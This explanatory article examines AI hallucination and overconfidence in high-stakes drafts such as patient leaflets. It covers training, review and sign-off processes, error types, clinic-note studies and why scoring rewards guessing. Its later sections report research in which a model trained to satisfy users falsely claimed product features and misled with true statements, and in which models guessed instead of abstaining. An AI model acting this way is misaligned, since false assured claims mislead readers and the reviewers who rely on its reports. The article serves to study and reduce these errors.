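# AI Hallucination and Overconfidence in High-Stakes Content, and the Review That Catches It

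## How AI drafts are made, and what makes content high-stakes

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request. Lawyers use it to draft court filings, clinicians to draft messages to patients, officials to draft reports, and web publishers to draft articles and descriptions of pictures. The drafts usually read well, but some contain false statements in the same assured tone as the true ones. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls these statements hallucinations in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), and some have been published. A common safeguard is to have a qualified person read, correct and sign the draft before release. How well that works depends on how the software produces text, who does what between drafting and publication, and how much an error harms the reader.

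### How a language model writes

A language model writes by predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), adding it to the text and predicting again. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After training on a very large amount of text, it is more likely to predict "right", "around" or "back". Several endings are plausible and the model chooses among them partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. A hospital that asks twice for the same leaflet may get two different texts, and checking one does not verify the other.

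Developers call this first stage pretraining. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. A model that writes from its weights alone has no document to consult.

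A model that has only been pretrained does little more than continue text. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) demonstrates this by giving two versions of a small model the same prompt, in which someone feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The pretrained version continues the passage because nothing in its training marked the words as part of a conversation. Turning it into an assistant takes further training, called post-training.

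In much of post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. One method bases the reward on which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, software can often compare the answer with a known solution. For open-ended writing, developers increasingly have a second model score the output against a rubric, or list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this makes the training depend heavily on the quality of the scorer. A patient leaflet is open-ended writing, and nobody has an answer key for a whole leaflet, so the feedback depends on what a person or another model judged to be good.

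People usually use a model as part of a system, which combines one or more models with other software such as a chat window, filters and web access. Many systems add retrieval, in which the software searches the web or a chosen set of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the request. A hospital can use retrieval to supply its own prescribing guideline. The model still writes token by token, but it can draw on the retrieved text, and a reviewer can check the draft against it.

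Some models also take images. The software turns a picture into numbers that the model processes together with the tokens of a written request. The model then describes the picture by predicting one token after another, as it does when writing any other text. Publishers use such models to write alt text, the description of an image that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind people.

### From draft to publication

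A text that an organisation publishes under its own name normally goes through five steps: draft, edit, check, sign-off and publication. An editor makes the wording easy to follow, and a checker compares the statements with the evidence. At sign-off, a named person approves the content for release and takes responsibility for it. Job titles vary, and in a small organisation one person may do several of these jobs. The British government's *Publications flowchart* has the same core steps, but it starts with a user need and research, includes repeated writing and editing, and splits the work between a subject lead and a content designer.

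The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website GOV.UK, separates editing from fact-checking. Under its *Mainstream content publishing process*, GDS sends new text to the relevant government department, which passes it to subject experts and returns their comments to a team lead at GDS. If a fact has to change, GDS amends the text and reviews it internally again; otherwise, the text goes to be published. Experts who find a mistake must state where it is, what is wrong and why, but they do not send rewritten text. GDS's *Fact checking content on GOV.UK* gives the example "the fee is £150, not £130". Because presenting information clearly is a separate job from checking its accuracy, GDS will not publish a department's own wording directly, even if the department has signed it off.

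At the London hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas', clinicians or specialists write health information and trained editors check it, according to the trust's *Safe and reliable health information*. Each finished item carries a four-digit number and a review date to show that it went through this process. The trust also displays the PIF TICK, an outside quality mark. According to the Patient Information Forum's *PIF TICK Criteria at a glance* (2024), an organisation earning the mark must name a person accountable for the quality of its information, record its evidence sources, involve suitable experts, test the material with users, follow a sign-off process and document any use of AI.

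AI can enter this chain at more than one point, most obviously at the first draft. *Can Large Language Models Draft Safe, Reliable Patient Leaflets* (Suleman, Massraf and Licenik, 2025) compares seven AI-written leaflets on driving after a stroke with the leaflet from the Stroke Association, a British charity. It assesses their readability, reliability and factual accuracy, and how easily a patient could act on the advice.

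A model can also be used later, to edit an existing draft. In *Bridging the Health Literacy Gap for Patients With Oral Cancer*, researchers had several chatbots simplify a leaflet that experts had already reviewed. The best version scored 81.2 on the Flesch scale, where a higher score means easier reading, up from 65.7 for the original. The researchers then had experts review that version for clinical accuracy and faithfulness to the original message. A second review made sense because a model can change a sentence's meaning when simplifying it, and the first review covered only the original wording.

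When a model writes the first draft, the checker may also be the first person who knows the subject to read it. At Guy's and St Thomas', the writer is a specialist who has considered each statement before an editor sees it.

### What makes content high-stakes

High-stakes content is content whose errors can do serious harm before anyone corrects them. Whether a text belongs in that class depends on three tests:

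- How bad is the harm if a statement is wrong?
- Can anyone undo it?
- Can the reader check the statement before acting on it?

The stakes of an error depend on how much harm it can do, whether the harm can be undone, and whether someone is likely to catch it. Wrong visiting hours on a hospital's website are a low-stakes error, because they waste someone's trip and a phone call would have prevented it. An invented precedent in a court filing is worse because it can damage a client's case, but the opposing lawyers can look it up, and a judge can sometimes let the filer correct it. A wrong dose in a patient leaflet is high-stakes by all three measures. It can injure or kill, a correction can't reverse a stroke, and the patient is unlikely to notice the error because he or she is reading the leaflet to learn the dose.

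Severity is a threshold, because a trivial error stays trivial even if nobody can ever correct it. Above that threshold, the other two tests measure how likely a correction is to arrive in time. They also make the stakes depend on the audience, because a pharmacist may spot a misprint in a dosing table that a patient would follow.

Rules on AI tend instead to define high-stakes content by its subject and by whom it is for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds users of the company's Claude models, lists eleven high-risk areas, among them legal advice, credit, housing and medical recommendations, including doses. The rule for these areas covers advice and decisions about a particular individual, but not general educational content, such as an explanation of how a treatment works. A leaflet that a hospital gives to everyone on a certain drug would probably fall outside the rule. It is clearly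 high-stakes by the three tests, though, and one wrong figure in it can reach far more people than a wrong figure in one patient's treatment plan.

### An example: the blood-thinner leaflet

Take a hospital leaflet for patients starting a blood-thinning drug. The hospital, the leaflet and all its figures are invented. These drugs slow clotting. Too much can cause dangerous bleeding, and too little can leave the patient at risk of a clot or a stroke.

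The leaflet's text contains 40 checkable claims, statements that someone can compare with a source and mark right or wrong. They cover, for example, what to do after a missed dose, which painkillers to avoid and which signs of bleeding mean a patient should call an ambulance. The sentence "Take one tablet twice a day with food" contains three claims, about the number of tablets, how often to take them and taking them with food. The leaflet also has a dosing chart, with alt text for patients who cannot see it, and ends with six references to clinical guidelines and studies.

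The number of claims matters because even a small error rate can produce several errors across many claims. If a model got 95% of its claims right, a leaflet of this length would contain two false ones on average. That count doesn't include information the leaflet should mention but leaves out. In *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, seven cardiologists and pharmacists judged chatbots' answers to patients' questions about five blood thinners, and scored the completeness of key safety information separately from accuracy.

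Suppose a member of the hospital's communications staff asks an AI system for the draft and supplies the hospital's guideline through retrieval. An image-reading model writes the alt text from the chart. An editor tidies the wording, a pharmacist checks the content, and a senior doctor signs. The hospital then prints the leaflet and puts it on its website. The NHS's *How can I use generative AI tools to create patient information leaflets*, a page of library advice for British health staff, suggests creating leaflets from a hospital trust's guidelines in much this way. It tells staff to check the output against the source documents and with subject experts.

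### The argument for reviewed AI content

That advice rests on the belief that readers need less protection from an AI text once a competent person has reviewed it. *California AB 3030* (2024), a state law on AI-written messages to patients about clinical information, is based on the same belief. Such a message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it.

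A similar European Union rule, in force since 2 August 2026, obliges organisations to label published AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, including public health. The text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or body holds editorial responsibility for it. In its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the European Commission says it wants reviewers with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and it treats fact-checking as the minimum. A spelling check, a cursory approval or a review by software alone does not count. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the review. The Commission's examples of exempt texts include AI-written public safety warnings that an official approves before they go out.

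Both laws let a review replace a warning to the reader, though neither declares reviewed text safe. That makes most sense if the review removes most of what the warning was about, or at least gives the reader someone to hold responsible. Anthropic is more cautious in its high-risk areas. Its policy requires a meaningful review by a qualified person, who remains responsible for the accuracy of the advice, and even then the individual must be told about the AI.

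The reasoning behind such rules seldom appears in full. Set out step by step, it has four premises:

1. Checking can find the errors in a draft.
2. Qualified reviewers notice them.
3. Several checks together leave few errors.
4. A signature makes someone do the checking and answer for it.

The conclusion is that reviewed AI content is safe enough to publish.

For the leaflet, the first premise means that each of the 40 claims, the chart's description and the six references can be checked against something that would expose a mistake. The second requires the pharmacist to see the wrong figure on the page and be able to recognise that it is wrong. The third means that the pharmacist or the doctor will usually catch an error the editor misses. The fourth means that a doctor whose name is on the leaflet has a reason to make sure somebody actually checked it, and a patient who is harmed knows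 whom to ask.

The standard for a leaflet has to be "safe enough" rather than "free of errors", because specialists who write leaflets by hand make mistakes too. How many errors are acceptable depends on how they could affect the reader. Two errors among 40 claims would be a nuisance if they were in the visiting hours, but could kill someone if they were in the doses.

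## What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean either that a model's statement is false or that the source supplied with the request does not support it. A statement can have one fault without the other, so a hospital that asks a pharmacist to remove hallucinations from a leaflet has to say which it means.

### False, or unsupported by the source

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the word entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation that had lost its connection with the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even a true one. As models improved, the meaning widened to include statements that were simply false.

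The same answer can be a hallucination in one of these two senses but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

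The blood-thinner leaflet can contain a true sentence that the hospital's guideline doesn't support, or a false one that it does. Suppose the guideline doesn't mention alcohol, but the draft correctly says, "Heavy drinking raises your risk of bleeding." Now suppose the guideline misprints a 5 mg dose as 10 mg, and the draft repeats the error. A pharmacist who checked the draft only against the guideline would query the harmless sentence about alcohol and approve the dangerous dose.

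*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) calls these factuality and faithfulness errors, and also separates text that contradicts a source from text that adds to it. If an article reports that the American regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary in which the regulator rejected it contradicts the article. A summary that mentions Chinese tests of a COVID-19 vaccine adds a claim that the article neither supports nor refutes. A reviewer can confirm the contradiction with the article alone, but needs another source to check the addition.

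For publication, it makes sense to count both faults, so a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is either false or unsupported by the source the model was given. The sentence about alcohol counts because the pharmacist has to confirm it elsewhere or cut it. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the research, also counts a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the model's training data supports it. A hospital could not apply that test because its staff cannot search the training data.

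Liu and colleagues want anyone who measures hallucinations to state what counts as the truth, what information the model could access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A checker can then mark each claim true, false or unknown. Under their definition, an output *y* contains a hallucination if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one of its claims *c*, where *x* is the request and *T* is the rule for judging claims. Unknown claims do not count, so this definition is narrower than the broad one above. If the guideline were the only reference, the sentence about alcohol would be marked unknown.

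Under their definition, a single wrong claim also makes the whole text count as an error, which can change the error rate a great deal. A model that got 95% of the leaflet's claims right would have an error rate of 5% per claim. If the errors were independent, about 87% of such leaflets would contain at least one, and that would be the error rate per leaflet.

### What a reviewer must do to find each error

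Errors in a draft also differ in the work it takes to find them.

| Error | Example in the leaflet | How a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: the model invents a thing, such as a study, a quotation or a court case | A reference to a trial that nobody ran | Search for the trial in a database |
| Unsupported claim: a real source does not contain the statement tied to it | A reference to a real trial that did not measure strokes, after a sentence about strokes | Open the source and look for the finding |
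| Outdated fact: the statement used to be true | A dose from a guideline that the hospital has since replaced | Check the source's date and look for a newer edition |
| Miscalculation: the figures are right but the result is wrong | "Two 5 mg tablets a day, 15 mg in total" | Redo the sum |
| Omission: the draft leaves out something it needed to include | No warning about painkillers that increase bleeding | List what the leaflet must contain, then look for each item |

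Comparing the draft with its source will not expose an outdated fact if the source is also outdated, so Liu and colleagues recommend naming a particular version of the reference. The comparison can also miss a miscalculation, because the guideline may list the tablet's strength and the number of tablets but not the total dose.

An omission is not a hallucination, because it makes no statement that could be false or unsupported. A reviewer who checks a draft sentence by sentence will therefore miss an omitted warning. To catch it, the reviewer needs a list of required contents from the guideline or a specialist, preferably before reading the draft, which could influence their view of what should be included.

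### Three hard cases

Suppose the leaflet contains the sentence "A 2019 trial found that this drug halves the risk of stroke." The trial is real, but its researchers never measured strokes. The drug may still halve the risk, and another trial may have shown this, but the claim about the 2019 trial is false, so the sentence is a hallucination under either definition. A reviewer who only checks that the reference exists will miss the error.

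Alt text is harder, because the source is a picture. Suppose a photograph on the hospital's website shows two adults and a child in a waiting room, all with neutral expressions, and the model describes them as "a happy family". Cossio divides errors about images into wrong objects, wrong attributes and wrong relationships. "Happy" is an attribute that the faces do not show, and "family" is a relationship that the picture cannot establish. Both words might be true, but the photograph does not support them, so they are hallucinations under the broad definition. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, they would be unknown if the photograph were the only reference. The broad definition suits alt text better, since the text has to stand in for the picture. A reviewer has to look at the photograph and check what in it supports each word. If a reliable caption identifies the three as a family, the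 reviewer can keep that word but still has to remove "happy".

In the last case, the hospital has a model shorten the leaflet to five sentences. All five are true and supported by the guideline, but the warning about painkillers is missing. A hospital that reports only its hallucination rate would count this summary as perfect, even though it could injure someone. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls a related fault "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead. Its example is a sales assistant that mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Paltering is deliberate and the missing warning may not be, but the danger to the patient is the same.

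### Errors in 356 clinic notes

A pilot at the University of California, Davis, counted omissions separately. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used it to help write 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts, or 4.7%, for four kinds of error:

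- An accidental inclusion was real information from the visit that the software got wrong, attributed to the wrong person or should have left out.
- An accidental omission was something the physician would have included without the AI.
- A hallucination was false information that nobody had discussed.
- Bias was anything included or left out that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable or legally protected group.

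For each error, the physician also rated the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

| Error | Notes affected | Share of the 356 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 | 11.5% | 9 |
| Inclusion | 33 | 9.3% | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1% | 2 |

Omissions were more common, but hallucinations were more often serious. Physicians gave a 4 or 5 to 22% of the hallucinations and 11% of the omissions. One draft rated 4 told the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. A draft rated 5 left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. Overall, 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5, while 242 (68%) got a perfect score.

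The pilot defines hallucination narrowly. In one draft, the software recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Under the pilot's definitions, this appears to be an inclusion, because somebody had mentioned the drug. Under the broad definition it is a hallucination, because the statement is false and the conversation does not support it. If every inclusion were of this kind and none appeared in a note that also contained a hallucination, using the broad definition would raise the rate from 11.5% to 20.8% for the same notes.

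These ratings show that the software made all four kinds of error and that some were dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it made them. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. They may have skipped their busiest days, or been more likely to report a draft that had annoyed them. Extending the 5.3% to all 7,545 notes would give about 400 with a serious error, but the sampling doesn't justify that estimate. Even a random sample of 356 notes would leave a range of roughly 3% to 8% for the true rate.

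Each physician also rated drafts about their own patients, usually within hours of the visit, which helped because the physician had been in the room. But nobody compared the drafts with a recording, and no second person rated them, so an error that the physician forgot or overlooked went uncounted. The omission figure, however, could be too high because it depends on what a physician would have written, and some physicians write longer notes than others.

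The software's vendor also supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians typically changed about 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. They may have read those notes and found nothing to fix, since two-thirds of the rated drafts needed no correction.

### The dispute over the word

Some critics object to the word "hallucination". A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, but a language model does not perceive anything. The word also suggests a malfunction, although a model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the medical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. This term avoids the idea of perception but still suggests that a model normally recalls the truth and that an error is a lapse.

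In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that "bullshit" is a better word than "hallucination". They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced with indifference to the truth, unlike a lie, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. They argue that developers design language models to produce convincing text, not to represent the world. A model without intentions can't intend to tell the truth, and if it does have something like intentions, its aim is to sound like a person. Either way, they conclude, the model is indifferent to truth, so everything it writes is bullshit, including the sentences that happen to be true.

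This argument is useful in practice because, if true and false sentences come from the same process, a reviewer should check all of them and not just the ones that look odd. But Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, doubts that something without a mind can be indifferent to the truth, or even count as a speaker. She proposes that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. By that definition, not every system has to bullshit, though some do. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave her a detailed account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. A month later, the same prompt produced the answer that there was no record of such an incident.

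The main objection, from Routledge's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), is that a model can track the truth indirectly. He compares the model to a compass, which responds only to a magnetic field but still helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence.

Researchers have looked for such tracking inside models with probes, small programs trained to read a model's internal activity. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to predict from the model's activity whether that label was correct. Right and wrong answers got each label equally often, so a difference between them, such as length, could not by itself reveal whether the label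 was correct. On two new sets of questions, the probe ranked a correct label above an incorrect one 57% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' activity therefore carries a weak signal of whether their answers are right.

The signal may also reflect memory more than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the errors of two small models into two groups. Some were close to blind guesses, such as a birthplace for a person who rarely appeared in the training data. Others came from strong associations, such as the false statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name. In one of the models, detection methods separated correct answers from the guesses with scores of 0.86 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For errors from strong associations, the scores fell to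 between 0.48 and 0.69, because the model's activity was much like its activity when recalling a fact.

A signal inside the model helps readers only if it affects what the model writes. Liang and colleagues tested this with a small model acting as a shopping assistant, before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying users. When the model had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after. The probabilities it assigned internally changed much less than its claims did. "Indifferent to truth" fairly describes how that model wrote after the training, but the result doesn't show that every model is indifferent by nature.

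## Why models produce plausible falsehoods

Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant made far more false claims after training that rewarded it for satisfying users. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem starts earlier, in pretraining, which makes some false statements likely even if the training text contains no errors. They add that the usual ways of scoring models then reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

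In November 2025, three chatbots were asked what PGGB stands for, and none answered that it didn't know. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

### Writing compared with judging

Kalai and colleagues start with an easier task than writing, in which the model has to mark statements as valid or as errors. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the researchers assume is free of errors. The other half are plausible errors drawn at random.

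A language model can take this test without extra training because it assigns a probability to any text. If the probability is above a cutoff, the statement counts as marked valid, and otherwise as marked wrong. The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. The theorem links the model's misclassification rate on this test to the share of errors in the text it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

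*V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of plausible errors, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is very small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

Suppose a model judges 80% of birthdays perfectly but cannot tell true from false for the other 20%. It will misjudge about half of those, so its misclassification rate is 10%. The theorem doubles that rate, so the model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong when it writes, less the two corrections.

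The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test, which divides half of its weight equally among the *E* possible errors. If the model rates a false statement above the cutoff, that mistake adds 1/(2*E*) to the misclassification rate. The model also writes that statement with a probability of more than 1/*E*, which adds at least twice as much to its error rate.

The opposite mistake is to rate a true statement too low. This leads to false statements only if the model is calibrated, meaning that how sure it is matches how often it is right. The proof needs only a weak form of calibration, in which statements below the cutoff make up about the same share of the model's writing as of the training text. If that share is 20%, the model writes low-rated statements 20% of the time, and nearly all of them will be false because wrong dates vastly outnumber right ones in that group.

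Pretraining pushes models towards this kind of calibration. If a model wrote low-rated statements too rarely, raising their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to raise them. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its writing would look nothing like the training text, so *δ* would be large.

### Facts that appear only once

A model trained on enough text can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the model has no basis for choosing one date over another.

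Kalai and colleagues estimate the number of such facts from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appear only once, about a fifth of the next facts sampled will be new. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others the data missed.

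The full result subtracts 2/*E*, *δ* and a term for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 19%. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats a birthday that wasn't in the training data as if it were chosen at random after training, because training can't depend on it. No training method could therefore have made the model favour the correct date. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen and errs at close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate.

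The blood-thinner leaflet needs the usual dose of a common drug, which appears in thousands of documents, and the phone number of the hospital's own clinic, which may appear in one or none. A model writing from its weights alone is much more likely to invent the phone number than the dose.

Experiments on small models broadly support the theorem. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models on facts about films. These models predict each item only from the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. To test calibration, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on invented biographies, and late in training they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Calibration got worse and hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, a trade-off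 that the theorem allows. But in two versions of GPT-2, an older model, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8% to 10%. All these models are tiny by current standards, and Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the paper tested, reviewed it.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports errors in 66.9% of mentions of precedents and 14.8% of mentions of statutes. This gap is consistent with models making more errors about material that is rarer in their training text. Statutes probably appear there more often than most single judgments do, though the study didn't measure that.

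Invented references are harder to explain this way. A published study usually appears many times, such as on its author's website and in other studies' reference lists, which means few studies should be singletons. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store titles, and that a database built from the same text would be more reliable. They explain miscounted letters similarly, since a model processes tokens rather than letters. The pharmacist therefore can't assume that the leaflet's six references are right just because the trials are famous.

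### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or say that it doesn't know, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 40% chance of being right therefore earns 0.4 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

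Now suppose each error loses *L* points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. With a penalty of 3, the model that has a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, and should abstain. Answering and abstaining have equal expected scores when *p* equals the threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. If a wrong dose in a leaflet did 99 times as much harm as a right one did good, the model should state a dose only when its probability of being right was above 99%.

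Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade each answer out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors scores 5 or 6.

They also tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, even though it made more than three times as many errors. When the prompt stated that only correct answers earned credit and that the model should make its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and scored higher, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

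Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule into every question in this way. To test the idea, they applied a simple method for reducing hallucinations to four models. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the system replies "I don't know". The table gives each model's average score on SimpleQA without and with this check.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
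|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score when there was no penalty and no stated rule, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to leave it out. It raised every score under the other three conditions. The gain under a stated rule with no penalty is less impressive because it came from a different method. Abstaining made no sense there, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

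Stating the penalty helped even without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had declined every question. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a chatbot how bad an error would be for them.

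### Errors that survive retrieval

Retrieval lets a model copy a rare fact from a document, which reduces errors. In 2023, some legal research companies advertised it as a way to avoid hallucinations altogether. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested tools from two of the largest, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

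Later systems have the same problem. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested every combination of four models and two search methods on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one claim that was unsupported or contradicted. GPT-5 with keyword search made such a claim in 8% of its answers on the civil code and 20% on data protection. With the other search method, its rates were 22% and 36%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

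Models produce falsehoods partly because their answers are long, and each additional claim is another chance for error. On data protection law, only 1.5% of the claims from GPT-5 with keyword search were faulty, but its average answer contained about 18 claims.

Errors can enter at several points, even when a model searches for sources. The search may find nothing useful, and OpenAI points out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess in that case. The model may also find the right passage but add something to it. In other cases the source is real but doesn't support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal citation is reliable only if the authority supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. Similarly, a model drafting the leaflet might retrieve the hospital's guideline for a different blood thinner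 and copy the dose correctly, so that the leaflet cites a genuine source for a dose that is wrong for the patient.

The request itself can also cause the error. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on hand-written questions that contained a false assumption the system needed to reject. If a staff member asked for a paragraph on why patients should double the next dose after missing one, the model might give reasons for doubling it.

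### Objects that usually belong in the scene

Retrieving more documents may not make alt text more accurate. A model that describes pictures draws on the image and on what it learned in training about which things usually appear together. Many invented objects probably come from these learned associations, which can outweigh what is visible when part of a picture is small, blurred or hidden.

Suppose 90% of the waiting rooms in a model's training pictures have a clock on the wall. In one photograph the wall is blurred, and the visible detail is three times as likely if there is no clock. That detail lowers the odds of a clock from 9:1 to 3:1, so a model that combined the evidence correctly would still put the chance of a clock at 75%. Mentioning a clock would be right for most such photographs but wrong for this one, because the room has no clock.

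The false claim about Barack Obama's birthplace came from the same kind of association, which could also cause errors in a description of the leaflet's dosing chart. If most charts of this type show a morning and an evening dose, the model may describe an evening dose that this chart doesn't contain, and a patient who can't see the chart is unlikely to notice.

### Signals that a model should abstain

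To abstain when it should, a model needs some internal signal that separates questions it can answer from those it can't. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this signal just before the model writes its first token. It compared the score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer with the score of the likeliest token that would begin an abstention. The questions came from three sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones have no definite answer, and others come with a text that lacks the necessary information.

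Across ten small models, the difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average score of 0.81, where chance is 0.5. Yet the scores still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues then traced the choice to a small group of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Components in earlier layers pushed towards an answer, while others in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly to change the outcome. Amplifying the later components even a thousandfold left the rate of wrongly attempted answers largely unchanged. A small separate program that read the activity of all these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own scores did.

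Better Than Good's *Why AI models hallucinate* reports that in 2025 Anthropic found a circuit for declining to answer in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The circuit is active by default on every question, and the model answers only if something overrides it. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that traces some hallucinations to misfires in circuits that recognise names. A familiar name could switch off the refusal even if the model had never learned the fact in question. This might be how a draft comes to cite a real, well-known trial for a result the trial never produced.

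This evidence is limited because most of the unanswerable questions in Nguyen and colleagues' tests were ones that nobody could have answered from the material given. A question about a real fact that the model never learned may leave a weaker trace.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

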